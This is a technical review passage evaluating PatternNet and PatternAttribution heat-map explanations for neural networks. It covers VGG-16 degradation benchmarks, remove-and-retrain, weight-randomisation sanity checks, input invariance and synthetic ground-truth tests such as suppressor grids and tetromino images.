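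Much of this follows from the rules. The z-rule multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so noise in a pixel directly changes the heat map. The other three rules use the pixel values only indirectly, through the responses of the hidden units. Stability is therefore weak evidence that a heat map is right, because a heat map that ignored the image would be the most stable.

The noise also differed from pixel to pixel, so a filter could not cancel it the way it could cancel the lamp.

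With the noise at 0.2, the a⁺-rule often assigned more importance to the black regions beside a digit than to the digit itself. That could be correct, because the shape of a digit depends on where ink is missing. In the image of a 4, the rule marked the open space at the bottom, where an extra stroke would make an 8. But nobody knew which pixels should count as important in these images. Kindermans and colleagues judged the heat maps by eye, called the evaluation preliminary and asked for benchmarks in which the relevant part of the input is known.

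### Single units in VGG-16

A year later, Kindermans and colleagues measured the quality of signal estimators with ρ, which is high if no linear readout can recover a unit's output from the part of the input that the estimate leaves out. They tested the fitted estimators and readouts on the 50,000 validation images. They published the results as curves rather than tables, so the ranking of the estimators is clearer than how much they differ.

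Random directions, the baseline, removed almost no correlation. The filter direction removed more in the first layer, which suggests that the filters there resemble the patterns, but in higher layers it removed little more than a random direction. The linear and two-component estimators removed much more throughout the network. They performed about equally in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-component estimator was best in the dense layers.

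If a unit's weights pointed along its pattern, the filter would score as well as the linear estimator. Its lower score is therefore good evidence that the weights of most units in VGG-16 differ from their patterns, as the theory predicts for units that cancel distractors.

It is harder to tell how much they differ, because a small error can lower ρ more than a large one. Suppose we add a third input to the two-input example. The unit ignores this input, which has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The filter is now (1, −1, 0) and the pattern is (1, 0, 0).

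| Estimated direction | Distance from the pattern | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| (0.5, −0.5, 0) | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The first direction is nearly right, but it leaves −0.1y in an input that contains almost nothing else, so a readout can easily recover y from it. The second is the rescaled filter. Its error is larger, but the distractor partly hides that error. Hidden layers probably contain many inputs that are almost always zero, so the weights there could score as badly on ρ as random directions and still be closer to the patterns.

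### Removing patches from the image

ρ tests one unit at a time, so Kindermans and colleagues also ran an image degradation test on the whole network:

1. Compute a heat map for the class that the network originally chose.
2. Divide the image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and add up the heat map values in each patch.
3. Replace the patch with the highest total by its own average colour.
4. Measure the network's confidence in the original class, then continue with the next patch, for up to 100 patches.

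The faster the confidence falls, the better the heat map is supposed to be. After 100 steps, the test has altered about 16% of a 224 by 224 pixel image.

The two-component estimator produced the fastest fall by a large margin. The identity estimator came next, just ahead of the filter, followed by the linear estimator and then a random order. The linear estimator had scored higher than the filter on ρ in every part of the network, but it did worse than the filter when the same rules were used to explain a whole image.

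One plausible reason is that ρ also includes inputs for which a unit is inactive, although an inactive unit passes nothing back. The single pattern is a compromise between the inputs that activate the unit and those that don't. In the example with eight inputs, this pattern was (0.5, −0.5) and had a perfect ρ, but the right direction for the inputs that activated the unit was (1, 0).

The dense layers may also matter more than their number suggests. The backward pass goes through all three before it reaches a convolutional layer, so errors in them affect every layer below. Using linear patterns in the convolutional layers and two-component patterns in the dense ones would show how much of the loss comes from the dense layers.

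A good score for each unit doesn't guarantee a good explanation of the network. ρ also can't detect problems that arise only when the backward pass combines units, such as counting a shared signal several times.

### Later benchmarks on VGG-16

The large margin in the 2017 test was a margin over the z-rule, the w²-rule and linear patterns. Schwarzenberg and Castle later ran a similar degradation test with stronger competitors, on the same 50,000 images. They compared Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients with nine other methods and a random order, and again published only curves. From worst to best, the order was:

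- random
- the plain gradient
- gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which performed similarly
- VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image
- PatternAttribution, Guided Backpropagation, Expected Gradients and two versions of SmoothGrad, all about equal
- Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Expected Gradients is a form of Integrated Gradients with baselines taken from the data. PatternAttribution performed better than Integrated Gradients but only as well as Guided Backpropagation, which uses no patterns.

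Schwarzenberg and Castle consider their method definitively better only than methods without adjustable settings, such as PatternAttribution and Guided Backpropagation, because the others might do better with different settings. For their own method's settings, they used 25 points on the line and a baseline of 0, which is mid-grey because they had scaled the pixels to between −1 and 1.

In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) reported numerical results for PatternAttribution, using patterns from the original VGG-16 study. They removed square tiles from ImageNet images twice, once starting with the most relevant tile and once with the least relevant. If the heat map is good, the network's confidence should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so they used the area between the two confidence curves as the score. They also tested 11,849 images in which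 a box around the object covered less than a third of the image. For a box of n pixels, they measured the share of the n highest-scored pixels that lay inside it.

| Method on VGG-16 | Degradation, 8×8 tiles | Degradation, 14×14 tiles | Share inside the box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 |
| Saliency map | 0.326 | 0.362 | 0.393 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.396 |
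| SmoothGrad | 0.438 | 0.455 | 0.399 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.440 | 0.457 | 0.404 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.460 | 0.493 | 0.373 |
| LRP, α = 1 and β = 0 | 0.471 | 0.486 | 0.397 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.419 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.593 |

Grad-CAM computes a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Guided Backpropagation. The information bottleneck, introduced by Schulz and colleagues, adds noise inside the network and estimates how much information each image region provides to the prediction. They chose its settings using the degradation test, so it had an advantage in the first two columns.

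PatternAttribution ranks in the middle of the table. The z⁺-rule (LRP with α = 1 and β = 0), which distributes relevance only among positive contributions, did slightly better on both degradation tests without estimating anything from data. PatternAttribution did slightly better than the z⁺-rule on the box test, although another LRP variant, not in the table, reached 0.441.

The box test measures whether a heat map highlights the object, but a correct explanation does not always do that. A network might recognise a locomotive by its tracks, and a correct heat map would then highlight the tracks and score badly.

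### What does a falling score measure?

Removing pixels creates images unlike any the network has seen in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect on ResNet-50, which classified 76.68% of the original ImageNet images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images altered the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the useful information, which the original network couldn't use.

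A fall in confidence can therefore mean that a heat map found important pixels, or that the altered image confused the network. The 2017 test altered far fewer pixels, so this confusion probably had a smaller effect, but the curves don't show how large it was. Replacing a patch with its average colour also erases an edge but barely changes a smooth patch. This may favour methods that highlight edges. Schulz and colleagues observed that PatternAttribution and Guided Backpropagation do so.

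More basically, this test does not match the theory behind PatternAttribution. If a linear unit's inputs average zero, replacing input i with its average lowers the output by exactly wᵢxᵢ, which is the attribution the z-rule assigns. No other method can make the output fall faster. For the filter (1, −1) and the input (1, −1), which is the sum of the signal (2, 0) and the distractor (−1, −1), replacing either entry with 0 lowers the output from 2 to 1. The z-rule's attribution is (1, 1), while PatternAttribution gives (2, 0), as if removing the second entry had no effect.

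In the linear case, where Kindermans and colleagues argue that PatternAttribution is right and the z-rule is wrong, the z-rule would score better on a degradation test. On VGG-16, PatternAttribution scored better. That result shows which patches affect the network's confidence, but it doesn't test whether the patterns recover the signal.

Hooker and colleagues built an artificial data set that illustrates this mismatch. Only four of its 16 inputs contained information about the label, and a distractor ran through the inputs. They removed the 12 uninformative inputs first, and the accuracy of a trained linear model fell quickly, presumably because it needed those inputs to cancel the distractor. When they instead trained a new model after each removal, accuracy didn't fall until they began removing the informative inputs.

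They proposed this procedure, called remove-and-retrain, as a better test. In this test, the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better on photographs than a random order. Three of the four authors had also worked on PatternNet, but they didn't include PatternAttribution. They warned against treating Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients as representative of other signal and attribution methods.

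One weakness of retraining is that it tests a new network, which may rely on different pixels from the one that produced the heat map. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that ranking methods by this test alone can be misleading, because the results depend partly on the structure of the data and on how smooth the heat maps are. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still considers it one of the more defensible tests, though it takes a lot of computation.

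### Brain recordings

In *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021), Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues applied remove-and-retrain to PatternNet and PatternAttribution. They recorded the brain activity of 88 participants, mostly teenagers, as each looked at 48 photographs of happy, sad, angry or fearful faces. Forty of the participants were autistic. For each participant, the researchers trained a small convolutional network to identify the emotion from the recordings for 47 faces, then tested it on the remaining one. Average accuracy was 86.0% for the non-autistic participants and 93.4% for the autistic ones.

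The results for the explanation methods are hard to interpret. According to the study's conclusion, LRP, PatternNet and PatternAttribution are the more reliable methods once more than half of the relevant features are gone. But according to its discussion, the methods identify necessary features only when less than half are gone, and a version of SmoothGrad is recommended because it is easiest to implement.

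The statistical tests don't clearly support PatternNet either. Its accuracy curve differed significantly only from that of a coarser version of its own ranking, which removed blocks of 47 consecutive time points, and not from that of random removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad differed significantly from random removal at removal rates of 70% and 90%.

Mayor-Torres and colleagues also used one average relevance map per group to decide what to remove, so they didn't test explanations of individual recordings. They whitened the recordings before training to remove correlations between inputs. If this worked, the first-layer patterns would point in almost the same direction as the weights, leaving little for the signal-based methods to correct in that layer.

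### Product reviews

In *Learning Explanations from Language Data*, Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt (2018) tried PatternAttribution on text. They trained a small convolutional network to distinguish positive from negative Amazon reviews, and it reached an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. The network represented each word as a list of numbers. They added up the attributions within each list and coloured the word red if the total was positive and blue if it was negative.

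Pairs of words with a clear sentiment received strong colours, while common words such as articles received little or none. Harbecke and colleagues considered these explanations meaningful, but they judged them by eye and didn't compare them with another method. They also noticed that highlighted words never appeared alone, which is expected because each of the network's 150 filters covered two neighbouring words.

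Harbecke and colleagues also propose a replacement for ρ, because ρ doesn't penalise an estimate for including distractor. Their criterion measures how well a readout can recover the output from the estimate and subtracts how well a second readout can recover it from the residual.

But the new criterion doesn't solve the problem, because it equals ρ for any estimate with w·S(x) = y. The filter w is itself a possible readout, and it recovers the output perfectly from any such estimate, so the first term is 1. Adding distractor to the signal doesn't change this, because the filter cancels the distractor.

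### Newer networks

A non-exhaustive search of preprints from 2023 onward found no test of PatternNet or PatternAttribution on vision transformers or other current architectures.

The VGG-16 benchmarks are a poor basis for predicting the result of such a test. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) found that rankings of attribution methods on convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to vision transformers. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) reports that rankings also differ greatly depending on the model, data set and test, although they stayed much the same between checkpoints of a single training run. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) evaluated 23 attribution methods with a test designed to avoid the problem of unfamiliar images, and found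 that common choices in network design consistently changed how well the methods did.

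## Do the explanations change when the network does, and only then?

An explanation of a network should depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test for this that doesn't require knowing the right explanation. The researcher replaces learned weights with random ones, redraws the heat map and compares it with the original. An edge detector would fail because its outlines depend only on the photograph.

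Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the last layer to the first. Only two of the methods they examined fully passed their checks, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). Guided Backpropagation was among those that failed. Methods that rely on patterns estimated from data are awkward to test this way. Schulz and colleagues left PatternAttribution out of their randomisation test because a network with new weights needs new patterns.

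### Random weights, other classes and random starting values

Sixt and colleagues did include PatternAttribution. They used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with 200 images from the validation set, and ran three tests:

1. Randomise the weights cumulatively from the last layer down, and compare the new heat map with the original.
2. Leave the network alone, but explain a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one.
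3. Leave the network alone, but replace the values that start the backward pass with random numbers. Do this with two random vectors and compare the results.

The first two tests used structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. Randomising the last layer can invert a heat map, so these tests also compared the original with the inverted map and kept the higher score. The third test used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Five random vectors for each image gave 1,000 backward passes to compare.

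PatternAttribution, DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation and most versions of LRP gave almost the same map for a random class as for the correct one, with an SSIM very close to 1. For the other methods, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. The first group's maps also stayed similar when Sixt and colleagues randomised convolutional layers as well as dense ones. In their example image, randomising VGG-16's last layer reversed the signs of PatternAttribution's map but left its shapes in place.

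In the third test, the two random vectors became more alike at every layer. Their cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for all methods except the z-rule and DeepLIFT, though one LRP variant with large negative shares converged less strongly on VGG-16. PatternNet was among the fastest to converge. PatternAttribution was slower but still converged exponentially.

Randomising the weights is the weakest of the three tests used as evidence against signal-based methods, because Sixt and colleagues do not say whether they estimated new patterns for the random layers. PatternNet's backward pass contains no weights. If the old patterns were kept, randomising the last layer could change only the scale and sign of PatternNet's picture, so the method would automatically fail the test. PatternAttribution would multiply new weights by old patterns, and a unit's shares would no longer add up to 1. The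 other two tests avoid this problem because they leave both the weights and the patterns unchanged.

### How the starting values get lost

Once an image has fixed which gates are open, PatternNet's backward pass multiplies a starting vector, which specifies the class to explain, by one matrix per layer. If the product of these matrices is close to rank 1, its columns are all nearly multiples of one vector c, so any starting vector gives approximately c times a number. The choice of class then affects little beyond the picture's overall size and sign. The picture still depends on the image, because the image determines the gates and therefore c.

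Sixt and colleagues trace PatternNet's convergence to the formula for the pattern, cov[x] w / var[y], which multiplies the filter once by the covariance matrix and rescales the result. Repeating this multiplication is called power iteration. It turns almost any vector towards the leading eigenvector, which for a covariance matrix is the direction in which the inputs vary most. Each pattern is the result of one step of power iteration, starting from its filter.

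In the two-input data with a distractor variance of 1, the filters (1, −1) and (0, 1) are 135 degrees apart. Their patterns, (1, 0) and (1, 1), are only 45 degrees apart, and the leading eigenvector, roughly (1, 0.85), lies between them.

A simple network, which is not from the paper, shows what happens over several layers. Suppose the data have two inputs, each with variance 1, whose covariance is 0.5, and every layer has two units that pass the inputs on unchanged. The patterns are then (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) in every layer, so PatternNet multiplies by the covariance matrix at each layer. This is power iteration, apart from the rescaling.

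| Layers passed | Explaining output 1 | Explaining output 2 | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (1.25, 1) | (1, 1.25) | 0.98 |
| 3 | (1.75, 1.63) | (1.63, 1.75) | 0.997 |
| 4 | (2.56, 2.5) | (2.5, 2.56) | 0.9997 |

Each layer multiplies the sum of the two numbers by 1.5 and halves their difference. After four layers, the pictures for the two outputs are practically the same, although the outputs are different functions.

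Sixt and colleagues concede that convergence to one direction may even be desirable for PatternNet, if that direction is the signal. The example partly supports this, because the two outputs are correlated and so their signals overlap. But the correct signal estimates are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) at any depth, with a cosine similarity of 0.80. Any similarity above 0.80 is an error caused by counting the shared part again at every layer. A single direction for all classes would be correct only if all classes had the same signal.

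### How strong is the tendency in VGG-16?

The link to power iteration shows a tendency for patterns to converge, but doesn't prove that they will. Power iteration moves filters towards the direction of greatest variation, but one step may not move them far. This is especially likely for a filter that cancels a strong distractor, because such a filter is nearly orthogonal to that direction. In the two-input data, the pattern of (1, −1) stays at (1, 0) however strong the distractor becomes, while the leading eigenvector moves towards (1, 1).

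The singular values of a matrix describe how much it stretches vectors. The first is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and the second is the largest factor for vectors at right angles to that one. In the plain network they are 1.5 and 0.5, a ratio of 3. Sixt and colleagues found a ratio above 6 for almost all of VGG-16's pattern matrices.

The ratios multiply only if the layers line up perfectly, in which case four layers with a ratio of 6 give 1,296. But if one layer multiplies the first number by 6 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse, together they multiply both numbers by 6 and lose nothing.

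There may be a further reason why the patterns of one layer resemble one another. Sixt and colleagues derive their formula for a₊ with the average output over active inputs, E₊[y], whereas Kindermans and colleagues subtract the average over all inputs, E[y]. Rewriting the numerator of their version gives

cov₊[x] w + E₊[x] (E₊[y] − E[y])

where cov₊ is the covariance among active inputs. The second term adds a positive multiple of the average active input to every pattern. Behind a ReLU this average has no negative entries, and it is probably similar for many units in a layer, which would pull their patterns together whatever the covariance matrix looks like.

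### Why PatternAttribution is a harder case

In the plain network, PatternAttribution returns its starting vector unchanged after any number of layers, because w ⊙ a is (1, 0) for the first unit and (0, 1) for the second. The results above therefore don't carry over directly to PatternAttribution, even though it uses the same patterns that make PatternNet converge.

The proof by Sixt and colleagues applies to chains of matrices without negative entries, such as those of the z⁺-rule, so it covers neither method. The columns of such a matrix span a cone in the positive corner of the space. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix mixes the columns in non-negative proportions, so the new columns stay inside the cone, and the cone shrinks. Under mild conditions (in the limit, no column may be zero and no two may be orthogonal), it narrows to a single direction. The theorem concerns infinitely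 many layers, but in a simulation with layer sizes like those of VGG-16, non-negative matrices converged to within floating-point precision after seven multiplications.

PatternAttribution's matrices can contain negative entries, and Sixt and colleagues say they could not prove that the method must converge. Instead, they measured singular values in VGG-16 and found that the first is much more dominant for w ⊙ a than for the plain weights. They also checked whether adjacent layers are aligned. Combining two layers made the first singular value less dominant for the plain weights, but more dominant in some layers for w ⊙ a. The whole analysis uses a single set of patterns.

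Each unit's shares add up to 1, so the positive shares always outweigh the negative ones, which may help explain what Sixt and colleagues found. If there were no negative shares, the theorem would apply. For example, if the two units of a layer divide their values as (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), four such layers turn the starting vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53), which have a cosine similarity of 0.99. In another simulation by Sixt and colleagues, chains with negative entries still converged as long as those entries had a small enough weight.

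DeepLIFT was the one modified backward pass that did not converge. It compares the image with a reference image and passes positive and negative differences back separately, but the two mix at each layer of weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT converged too.

### What is left in the picture

A converged heat map shows what the lower layers respond to in the image, which on ImageNet is often the main object. This may be why so few users noticed the problem. Sixt and colleagues point out that the usual test images contain only one class of object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. Such a map would be more misleading for a photograph of a cat beside a dog. When they used the z⁺-rule to explain one photograph first as a Persian cat and then as a King Charles spaniel, the two maps were nearly identical.

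Cosine similarity was measured separately at each position in the convolutional layers, so later layers can still make whole regions brighter or darker, even if they can't change the details within a region. For example, when the z-rule was used in VGG-16's dense layers and another LRP rule in its convolutional layers, the maps did change with the weights, but mostly by local rescaling. PatternAttribution also uses its own rule in the dense layers, where every unit is connected to the whole image, so the convergence there is global.

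Another repair is to compare the maps for different classes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that, with LRP, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of a network were randomised, but making the classes compete removed much of it. Sixt and colleagues examined two related methods, one of which subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. They found that both methods made the maps more sensitive to the class but did not remove the underlying convergence.

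### Objections to randomisation tests

Several researchers have since argued that randomisation tests reject methods too easily. Sixt and colleagues confirmed one problem, a bug in the original study's code that kept Guided Backpropagation's maps identical even after early layers had changed. The method still failed when they ran it correctly.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) raises a more basic objection. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and an untrained one probably does too, so their heat maps may match even if the method is faithful to both. The method would then fail the test because of the choice of images.

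To separate the two explanations, they designed tasks in which a trained network has to rely on different parts of the image. In one, half the digits were missing their lower half, and the network had to identify the incomplete ones. In another, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, and the trained network's maps highlighted the right object.

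This is a good defence of Guided Backpropagation against the original test, but it does little to defend PatternAttribution, which Yona and Greenfeld did not examine. The networks they compare also differ in their lower layers, so a method that depends only on the first layers could pass. Their objection does not apply to random starting vectors, because that test keeps both the image and the network fixed. They do not dispute that an explanation should depend on the model, and they conclude that the original test may be too weak to tell methods apart.

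Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, start from the contradiction that Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants do poorly when the weights change, yet clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients in a test that blurs the highest-scored regions of an image and measures how far the prediction falls. Several members of the group had helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in the answer, but their arguments can be checked independently.

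They first show that noisy maps score well under SSIM. The measure includes the covariance between two patches, which is about zero if the maps are noise. A method that returned random speckle would therefore get a nearly perfect score, and gradients in deep networks do resemble noise. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* notes that in the original study some metrics also registered a change between maps that looked very similar.

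Their other argument is that randomising only the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour intact:

- If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can, and a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after.
- In a residual network, the connections that skip a layer carry the same values as before. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the old ones.
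- Strongly active channels tend to dominate even under random weights. If one group of inputs is ten times as active as another group of the same size, their formula gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of contributing more to a unit with a positive output.

A good map should therefore stay partly the same, and the method whose map changes most is not necessarily the best. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a check of whether the weights have any effect, but reject it for ranking methods. They kept this argument in the peer-reviewed version of 2023 but softened its wording, warning against treating the test as a "primary" criterion rather than a sole one.

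This helps PatternAttribution by removing the presumption that an SSIM of, say, 0.7 is worse than one of 0.4. It also makes the failure with random weights less damning, since some of the similarity is legitimate. But it doesn't explain a cosine similarity of 0.99 between random starting vectors. The z-rule passes through the same lower layers and closed gates, yet it does not converge. Binder and colleagues do not discuss rank-1 convergence in their main argument.

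Their point about noise limits how much passing counts in a method's favour. Sixt and colleagues found that LRP stops converging if its negative shares are large enough, but its maps then become rather noisy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, from July 2026, treats randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for the task.

### Adding a constant to every input

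The opposite test changes the numbers that enter the network without changing what the network computes. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans and colleagues add a fixed image m to every input and subtract w·m from the bias of each first-layer unit. The unit's output is then

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

so all later values and the prediction stay the same. They argue that the explanation should stay the same too, and call this requirement input invariance.

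Subtracting 1 from both patches in the living room photograph turns the input (0.7, 0.3) into (−0.3, −0.7). The filter (5, −5) still returns 2 without a bias correction, because the two changes cancel. But gradient times input goes from (3.5, −1.5) to (−1.5, 3.5), so the wall now counts as evidence for a cat and the cushion with the cat on it counts as evidence against one. PatternAttribution returns (2, 0) in both cases.

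Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a handwritten-digit network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and an accuracy of 98.3%. They used three shifts. The first lowered every pixel by 1, so black went from 0 to −1. The second added a checkerboard. For the third, they drew a cat by hand and calculated the shift that would make gradient times input show that cat for one digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so the digit stayed visible.

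| Method | Lowered by 1 | Checkerboard | Cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, PatternNet | same | not reported | not reported |
| PatternAttribution | same | same | same |
| Integrated Gradients from black | same | changed | changed |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | changed | changed | changed |
| Gradient times input, z-rule | changed | changed | changed |

After the third shift, every attribution method except PatternAttribution visibly showed a cat as the explanation for a digit.

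PatternAttribution is stable because it uses only the gates, the weights and the patterns, not the pixel values directly. The shift doesn't change the gates or the weights. It doesn't change a linear pattern either, because covariance measures deviations from the mean. If every value of a pixel falls by 1, its mean also falls by 1, so the deviations stay the same. In symbols, cov[x + m, y] = cov[x, y].

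Kindermans and colleagues say that PatternAttribution is invariant by construction, but their argument has a gap for ReLU units. The formula they print for a₊ is not a true covariance, and adding a constant to the eight inputs in the earlier hand calculation changed a₊. Their heat maps may have looked identical because they reused the first network's patterns or because the difference was too small to see. The problem can affect only the first layer, because the inputs to all higher layers are unchanged.

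Passing this test is a modest achievement, since a method that always drew the same picture would also pass. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation pass because they too depend only on weights and gates. Kindermans and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the failing methods would have passed if the data had first been normalised to undo the shift. Integrated Gradients would have passed with a baseline that moved with the data, such as a black image plus the checkerboard. The failures do show that, unlike PatternAttribution with a true covariance, these methods depend on which colour the programmer encodes as zero.

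The test is still in use, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it alongside weight randomisation. Because the test compares networks that differ only in the first layer's biases, it can't detect that PatternAttribution's map depends on how a function is divided into layers.

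## Do patterns avoid false positives when the right answer is known?

Researchers who make the data themselves can check a heat map directly, because they know which pixels carry information about the label. A false positive is a pixel that the map marks as important although it carries no such information. Haufe and colleagues derived patterns to avoid this error, so signal-based methods should do well in such a test.

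Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, reused the eight-by-eight grid from the simulation by Haufe and colleagues. Each image is a sum of three parts:

x = λ₁ a y + λ₂ d ρ + λ₃ η

Here y is the label, −1 or 1, and ρ is the strength of the distractor, which is unrelated to the label. As in that simulation, the signal pattern a covers the two left corners and the distractor pattern d covers the two upper ones. The last term, η, is noise correlated between pixels. A classifier can use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left one, which makes the upper right corner a suppressor. Any importance assigned to the right half of the image is therefore a false positive.

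Wilming and colleagues scaled the three parts to the same overall size before weighting them. Even at the strongest signal, the signal's weight λ₁ was 0.08 and the other two weights were 0.46 each, so the distractor was almost six times as strong as the signal. Linear classifiers still reached near-perfect accuracy. The benchmark has 100 data sets of 1,000 images for each of five signal strengths.

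They used two scores. The first, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel gets more importance than a randomly chosen uninformative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the second, they set an importance threshold so that at least 90% of the uninformative pixels fell below it, then measured the share of pixels above it that were informative. This score hardly penalises a map for leaving out informative pixels, which makes sense because a model may not need all of them.

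The published scores appear only in plots. The linear pattern, PatternNet and PatternAttribution were consistently among the best methods on both measures and came close to a perfect score at the strongest signal. LRP, the deep Taylor decomposition and SHAP, which divides the output among the inputs by a rule from game theory, did moderately well. LIME and permutation importance stayed near an AUROC of 0.6. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs for altered copies of one example, while permutation importance shuffles one input across examples and measures how much the error grows.

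The two-input data show why shuffling fails. With the filter (1, −1), shuffling the first input raises the average squared error from 0 to 8/3, and shuffling the second raises it from 0 to 2. The second input, the suppressor, therefore gets three quarters as much importance as the first, which contains the signal. In the images, permutation importance and LRP gave the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, much more importance than the lower left, which contains only the signal.

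In an example map, PatternAttribution marked the upper left corner only weakly, although it contains signal. This is probably because the method multiplies the pattern by the weights, and a good filter gives less weight to a corner that the distractor contaminates. PatternNet and PatternAttribution also produced nearly the same map for a single image as the average map over all images. The rules predict this for a network without gates, though Wilming and colleagues call for further investigation.

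This benchmark shows that 800 training images are enough to estimate a pattern well, even under heavy noise. It is weaker evidence that patterns are better explanations, because Wilming and colleagues count a pixel as important if it is statistically associated with the label. In linear data the pattern measures that association, so another method could at best have matched it.

### Tetrominoes

The harder test is *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), a set of benchmarks in which a network has to tell a T-shaped tetromino from an L-shaped one. A tetromino is a shape made of four square blocks, as in Tetris. Each data set has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, with a background of white noise, smoothed noise or a photograph from ImageNet. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so pixels just outside a shape can act as suppressors for the pixels inside it.

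The benchmark has four versions. The last column of the table is not from the paper and applies to the two noise backgrounds.

| Version | What separates the classes | Is a single pixel in a shape associated with the label? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right | Yes, its average differs |
| Multiplicative | The same, but the shape weakens the noise instead of adding to it | Yes, but only its variance differs |
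| Moved and rotated | A T or an L anywhere, in any of four orientations | Hardly |
| XOR | Both shapes appear, with equal or opposite signs | No |

In the XOR version, each shape is either brighter or darker than the background. One class contains images in which both shapes are brighter or both are darker, and the other contains images with one of each. XOR, short for "exclusive or", is the standard example of a problem that no linear model can solve.

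Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a four-layer dense network and a convolutional network with four blocks. They explained only images that the models classified correctly. They compared sixteen explanation methods with four baselines that ignore the model: two edge filters (Sobel and Laplace), random numbers and the image itself. They did not test the linear pattern. It would find nothing in the multiplicative and XOR versions, because no pixel's average depends on the label in those versions.

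One of their measures, the earth mover's distance, is how far the importance in a heat map would have to be moved to cover the informative pixels evenly. Another, importance mass accuracy, is the share of total importance that lies on informative pixels, so a map with no false positives scores 1.

These scores, too, are available only as plots. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear version, and Clark and colleagues report that they were the best methods on XOR. PatternAttribution had the highest mass accuracy for XOR shapes on white noise in the dense network. But both methods did less well on most other nonlinear problems, and they did worse when the shapes moved than when they stayed in place. Neither method has XOR results for the convolutional network, because the networks built for the pattern software had trouble converging.

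No method was best in every setting. Smoothing the background lowered most scores, as one would expect if suppressors attract importance. When the shapes moved over a smoothed background, the Laplace filter, which does not use the network, scored better than nearly every explanation method.

In *EXACT*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe a prototype web platform that runs submitted explanation code on benchmarks of this kind and ranks the results. This would let researchers compare methods that they have so far tested on separate benchmarks. They had tried the prototype only on the tetromino images, but planned to add the eight-by-eight grid and a set of brain scans with artificial lesions.

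### Why moving shapes are harder

A pattern is an average over many images, so it is informative only if the signal appears in the same place each time. Suppose an object appears in one of three pixels at random, with a brightness y that averages zero. A linear unit adds up the three pixels, so its filter is (1, 1, 1). Each pixel contains the object a third of the time, so the pattern is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If an object of brightness 3 is in the first pixel, the signal is (3, 0, 0), but multiplying the pattern by the brightness gives (1, 1, 1). With a thousand possible positions, the estimated signal would be an almost even grey.

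Gates would solve this problem if the network had one hidden unit for each position and each unit's gate opened only when the object was at that position. A convolutional layer also helps, because its patterns are relative to the position of the filter. The explanation method does not control whether a trained network works in either of these ways.

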